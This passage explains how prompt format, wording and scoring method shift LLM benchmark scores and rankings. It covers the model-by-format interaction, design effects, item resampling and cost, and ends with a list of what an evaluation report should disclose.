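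But taken literally, this account implies that each of Hergert and colleagues' 2,880 templates measures something different. It also can't explain why changing only the threshold raises hits and false alarms together. It is more plausible when discrimination itself differs between formats, as it did for Bloomz-7B.

The choice between these accounts depends on what the evaluator needs to know. If a hospital plans to have a model label comments with a checklist, the attributes the model leaves out are real failures, even if it would have affirmed them when asked about each one separately. If a researcher wants to know whether a model has learned certain facts at all, a better result in any fair format is evidence that it has, as long as the model also rejects false attributes.

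## How can models be compared without the format deciding the result?

Giving every model the same prompt can make a comparison unfair, because a format that suits one model can hold back another. In the *SATA-BENCH* comparison, two of the seven small models rose from near the bottom of the ranking to the top when the format changed. Changes much smaller than switching from a checklist to yes/no questions can also affect which model scores higher.

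### How much do small changes to a prompt matter?

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the punctuation, spacing, capital letters and numbering in prompts for 53 tasks. These changes moved LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by as much as 76 percentage points. With ten formats per task, though, the median *spread* (the difference between a model's best and worst scores) was only 7.5 points.

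A format that worked well for one model often didn't for another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant, so noise alone probably doesn't explain them.

Those models are long out of date, and the scores of larger, newer ones vary less. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) reports an average spread across ten tasks of 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On some tasks, though, the two large models still had spreads of 8 to 10 points.

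*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows how many points each model lost on average with the most damaging change of each kind.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Typos, extra spaces and similar errors | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| Stray characters at the beginning or end | 0.8 | 1.9 |
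| Paraphrases | 5.7 | 0.4 |

An evaluator can avoid typos, so the last two rows are more relevant to choosing a format. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning and might have lost less with more reasoning. For Opus 4.5, reasoning reduced the average loss on the most harmful errors only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Among six open models, a single change altered the ranking in 63% of cases, but that figure counts even a swap between two models ranked next to each other.

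Some of this sensitivity comes from the scoring, and Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that most of it does. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates. When they scored Gemma 2 on school science questions by the probability it gave each answer option, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a grader compared the model's written answers with the right ones, the standard deviation was half a point. The change in scoring also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

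That is their most favorable result. On graduate-level science questions, the correlation for the same four models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Human annotators checked Gemma 2's answers to 50 of those questions and found that it answered 48% of them correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others. Better scoring therefore removes much, but not all, of the apparent sensitivity.

The two groups also disagree about which simple scoring method is unstable. Seleznyov and colleagues got steadier results from option probabilities than from matching the written answer to the expected text. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation was about 1.5 points with probabilities and 16 with text matching. Their prompts included two worked examples, which may have made the probabilities more reliable.

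Training hasn't solved the problem either, at least in small models. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) compared several ways to train models of up to 8 billion parameters on varied prompts. The gap between the best and worst prompts was still 40% to 57% of performance. The study scored answers by word overlap with the expected answer, which could exaggerate the gap.

Format is less likely to change a ranking when the models' scores are far apart. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about images in 48 formats that differed only in the option labels and punctuation. GPT-5.2-nano scored between 57.2% and 61.4% and GPT-5.2-mini between 67.6% and 71.8%, so the larger model was ahead in every format. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was only about 3 points ahead of its 7B version on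 average, and it scored lower than the 7B version in 7 of the 48 formats.

### A procedure for comparing models

An evaluator can measure how much the format affects the results of the models being compared, even though they can't find a format that is neutral for every model.

1. State what the score should predict. For a hospital that will use a checklist, the list prompt is the main test, and the other formats only help to explain errors. For a researcher interested in what a model has learned, a measure of discrimination such as $d'$ matters more. It is best to decide this before seeing any results, when there is no preferred ranking to protect.

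2. Write each attribute once and use the same words, background information and hints in every format. Even a sentence that seems irrelevant can matter. *MemToC* (2026) tests what models do when a tool contradicts their memory. Removing one sentence, which said that the tool could not be called again, made a model follow correct tools 9.3 points less often.

3. Set one rule for "don't know". Either every format allows it or none does. In a list prompt, the model can name the attributes it can't judge on a second line, and the evaluator counts any attribute on neither line as "no". Models react differently to this option. When Kreutner and colleagues removed "don't know" from survey questions, 73% of Llama 3.3 70B's responses were fully robust to the change, but only 11% of Llama 3.2 3B's were.

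4. Include equal numbers of true and false attributes overall, but vary the number of true ones per item so that the model can't rely on a fixed count. Report the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

5. Run every model on the same items with a list prompt, an itemised reply and separate yes/no questions. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) takes a similar approach by asking each question in matched multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open versions. Otherwise, a harder set of questions could look like a format effect. The program that reads the replies should accept any clear wording and count unreadable replies separately.

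6. Randomize the order of the attributes for each item, and use the same orders for every model. Kreutner and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B chose the same survey answer more than 20 times as often when it came last in the list instead of first.

7. Equalize the reasoning effort or report it. The same setting doesn't guarantee the same effort, because models usually reason less about each question when several share a prompt. The evaluator should at least record the number of reasoning tokens per attribute for each model and format.

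8. Repeat some of the calls without changing anything. If 12% of verdicts change when the evaluator repeats a prompt and 20% change between formats, only the difference of 8 points is evidence of a format effect. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once, so their estimate of how much the wording matters also includes ordinary variation between calls.

9. If the scoring uses a threshold, tune it for every model on items that are not in the test. The same rule applies to anything else that the evaluator fits to the data. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had graders compare pairs of responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness, and then fitted a weight for each attribute. They used 75% of the pairs to fit the weights and the other 25% to test them.

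Balancing the attributes means that the test's precision won't match its precision in use, where true attributes may be rare. With a hit rate $H$ and a false-alarm rate $F$, the precision for any share $\pi$ of true attributes is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi H}{\pi H+(1-\pi)F}.$$

A model with a hit rate of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 has a precision of 0.89 when half of the attributes are true, but only 0.47 when a tenth are. This assumes that both rates stay the same, which may not be true with a list prompt, because what the model has learned about how many attributes usually apply could affect its selection.

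A threshold has the same limitation. Seleznyov and colleagues tested *batch calibration*, which subtracts a model's average preference for each answer. It worked well when the answers were equally common. When 90% of the examples had the same answer, its performance fell more than that of any other method they tested, because it removed a preference that was justified. Evaluators who plan to use a threshold in practice should therefore tune it on items with a realistic share of true attributes.

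### Measuring whether the format favors a model

Suppose two invented models, A and B, get the following percentages of verdicts right on a balanced test.

| Format | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| List prompt | 81 | 74 | +7 |
| Itemised reply | 80 | 83 | −3 |
| Separate yes/no questions | 78 | 84 | −6 |

The format effect between the list prompt and separate questions is 81 − 78 = +3 for A and 74 − 84 = −10 for B. The difference between these effects is the *model-by-format interaction*:

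$$(A_{\text{list}}-A_{\text{yes/no}})-(B_{\text{list}}-B_{\text{yes/no}})=3-(-10)=13.$$

The interaction is also the change in A's lead, which falls 13 points, from +7 with the list prompt to −6 with separate questions. If both models had scored 10 points higher with separate questions, the format effect would have been large, but the interaction would have been zero and A would have kept its lead. An interaction doesn't always change which model leads. If A had been 20 points ahead with the list prompt, an interaction of 13 points would have left it 7 points ahead with separate questions.

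The itemised reply shows where the interaction comes from. Moving from the list prompt to the itemised reply changes only the reply rule and gives an interaction of (81 − 80) − (74 − 83) = 10. Moving from the itemised reply to separate questions changes only the context and gives an interaction of (80 − 78) − (83 − 84) = 3. Most of B's disadvantage with the list prompt therefore comes from having to select attributes rather than from seeing them together.

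Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, replaced words in benchmark questions with synonyms and tested 23 models. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, average accuracy fell by 7.7 points, but only about 1% of model pairs changed order. This is a large effect with little interaction. On SQuAD, a reading test, average accuracy fell by 3.4 points, yet 3% to 4% of pairs changed order, and GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th to 12th place. (The percentages of pairs are converted from the rank correlations that Kostić and colleagues report.) The average loss is therefore a poor guide to how much the ranking will change.

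The MMLU loss may also partly reflect harder questions. In one of their examples, the psychologist Abraham Maslow's "hierarchy of needs" became a "ladder of necessities", which is not the theory's name.

QSTN, the questionnaire software by Kreutner and colleagues, provides an example of a strong interaction. They had ten models answer as 7,530 participants in a US election survey and rate their feelings toward 16 groups from 0 to 100. They measured the distance between the distributions of the models' answers and the real participants' answers, so a lower number is better.

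| Model | One question per prompt | All questions in one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 16.39 | 17.62 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16.44 | 13.44 |

The larger model seems no better than the smaller one with separate questions, but it is better by 4.18 with all the questions in one prompt. The interaction between model and format is (16.44 − 13.44) − (16.39 − 17.62) = 4.23, so nearly all of the larger model's advantage depends on the format. Kreutner and colleagues estimated such interactions by including them in a regression. Their three largest models all matched the real participants better with one prompt, but the smaller models differed, so they recommend testing the specific model and task before relying on one format.

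The interaction between model and format also depends on the scale of measurement. If a change of format lowers one model's accuracy from 90% to 80% and another's from 70% to 51%, the second loses 9 more percentage points. But the odds of a right answer fall by about the same factor for both, from 9 to 4 and from about 2.3 to 1.04. When the models' scores are far apart, it is worth checking whether the interaction appears on both scales.

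### How certain is the difference?

A test with 200 items and 12 attributes per item produces 2,400 verdicts for each model, but they contain less information than 2,400 independent answers would, because verdicts on the same item are correlated. If a model misreads a news story or mistakes a penguin for a puffin, it can get several attributes wrong at once.

Statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*. For $m$ answers per item with an average correlation $\rho$ between them, it is

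$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With 12 attributes and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.2 = 3.2. The 2,400 answers therefore carry as much information as 2,400 / 3.2 = 750 independent ones. If a model is right 80% of the time, the 95% margin of error is about 2.9 percentage points, whereas treating the answers as independent would give 1.6. In practice, an evaluator has to estimate the correlation from the data.

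Adding items provides more information than adding attributes. Doubling the attributes per item from 12 to 24 doubles the number of answers to 4,800, but these are equivalent to only about 857 independent answers, up from 750. Using 400 items with 6 attributes each keeps the total at 2,400 answers, but makes them equivalent to 1,200 independent ones. Repeated calls reduce the noise in each verdict, but even a hundred runs on the same 200 items can't show how a model would do on others.

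The simplest way to get a correct interval is to resample whole items. The evaluator draws 200 items at random from the original 200, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each item keeps all of its verdicts, from every model and format. The evaluator calculates the interaction, repeats the procedure several thousand times, and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If several items come from the same document, the evaluator should resample documents instead.

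This method also accounts for both models answering the same items. An item that is hard for both lowers both scores, and some of that effect cancels out in the difference. If nothing cancelled, an interaction based on four scores near 80% would have a margin of about 5.7 points. In the example with models A and B, 200 items would be enough to detect the interaction of 13 points, but probably not one of 3. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

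Resampling can also show how uncertain the order of two models is. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) used a grader with 12 prompts to label the outputs of six models as harmful or harmless. In 83.6% of the resamples, a GLM model and a Claude Sonnet model changed order between at least two of the prompts. For the safest and least safe models, the rate was at most 1%. Two nearly equal models are likely to change order among 12 prompts by chance, so a high rate doesn't prove that the prompts have a consistent effect. An evaluator comparing two formats can report the share of resamples in which the leading model differs between them.

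### What does it cost?

For 200 items with 12 attributes each, the list prompt and the itemised reply take 200 calls apiece, while separate questions take 2,400. Running all three formats once takes 2,800 calls per model, so three runs on ten models would take 84,000. Cao and colleagues asked 21 graders about 87 attributes separately for 50,013 pairs of responses, with each pair shown in both orders, which took 182.7 million calls.

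The number of calls overstates how much more computation separate questions need. In Kreutner and colleagues' survey, separate questions took 16 times as many calls as one prompt with all the questions, but only about twice as long with Llama 3.3 70B on the same hardware (3 hours 22 minutes against 1 hour 35 minutes). Asking the questions one after another in the same conversation took longest, at 9 hours 29 minutes, because each new prompt repeats the earlier questions and answers. For models that reason, the amount of reasoning matters more than the number of calls. If reasoning shrinks at the typical rate when questions share a prompt, 12 separate questions use almost four times as many reasoning tokens as one itemised reply.

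An evaluator on a small budget can run the separate questions on a random 50 of the 200 items, which takes 600 calls. The margin of error for the interaction would then be about 11 points, so the test could detect only a very large interaction. Finding none would not be a good reason to drop the other formats.

Another way to save calls is to test many prompts on a few items each. In Polo, Xu and colleagues, in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, each prompt template gets a different small sample of the questions. A statistical model then fills in the missing results. In its basic form, the probability that template $i$ gives a right answer to question $j$ is

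$$P(\text{right})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is how well the template works and $\beta_j$ is how hard the question is. On MMLU, this method estimated how scores vary across 100 templates for the cost of two ordinary runs.

The basic form could fail for yes/no attributes because it assumes that a better template raises the chance of a correct answer on every question. A template that makes a model say "yes" more often raises accuracy on true attributes but lowers it on false ones. An evaluator can avoid this problem by fitting true and false attributes separately.

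### One format, the best format or an average?

Running all three formats gives the evaluator several scores for each model. Evaluators commonly use these scores to compare models in three ways, each of which measures something different.

Testing models in a single fixed format shows which is better for someone who will use that format. With the list prompt, A beats B by 81 to 74, which is the right comparison for the hospital with a checklist. But it can't show which model knows more, and it gives an advantage to a developer who has trained a model on that format.

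Comparing each model in its own best format shows which is better for someone who will adapt the prompt to the model they choose. In this comparison, B wins by 84 to 81. The evaluator has to try the same number of formats for every model and again choose each model's best format on separate items.

Averaging each model's scores over the three formats shows which model is better when users could choose any format. B is slightly ahead, with 80.3 to A's 79.7. But this average weights the formats equally, which assumes they are equally common. If four in five users wrote checklists and the rest used the other two formats equally, A would be ahead, with 80.6 to B's 75.9. An evaluator who doesn't know which formats people will use should publish the separate scores alongside the average.

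An average can also hide very poor results with some prompts. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4% with its worst prompt and about 45 points more with its best. Polo and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the median for typical performance, the 95th percentile for what an expert at writing prompts could achieve, and the 5th percentile for what a user without that skill might get. Three formats are too few for percentiles, but an evaluator can test several wordings within each format.

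A user can also ask in every format and take the majority verdict. Seleznyov and colleagues found that majority voting over differently formatted prompts reduced the average spread from 4.5 to 2.8 points for DeepSeek V3 and from 3.2 to 1.8 for GPT-4.1, with almost no change in accuracy. This result describes the model together with the vote, so it doesn't apply to someone who will ask only once.

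### What a report should disclose

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that every study publish at least the exact prompt template, the settings for generating text, the rule for ordering items, the number of prompt variants and the method for combining their scores. A comparison of attribute formats needs some further details:

- the intended use, and whether the evaluator chose the main format before seeing the results;
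- the full list of attributes, with the number of true and false ones per item;
- the hit rate and false-alarm rate for every model in every format, with intervals based on resampled items;
- the interaction for each pair of models that the report ranks;
- the rule for "don't know", and the number of abstentions, missing verdicts and unreadable replies;
- the exact version of each model, the dates of the runs, the reasoning setting and the reasoning tokens per attribute;
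- how often verdicts changed when the evaluator repeated the same prompt;
- any threshold, and the items used to tune it.

The most useful addition is a file that lists every verdict with its item, attribute, model, format and run. Readers who plan to use a different format, or who expect a different share of true attributes, can then work out which model is better for their purpose without rerunning the test.
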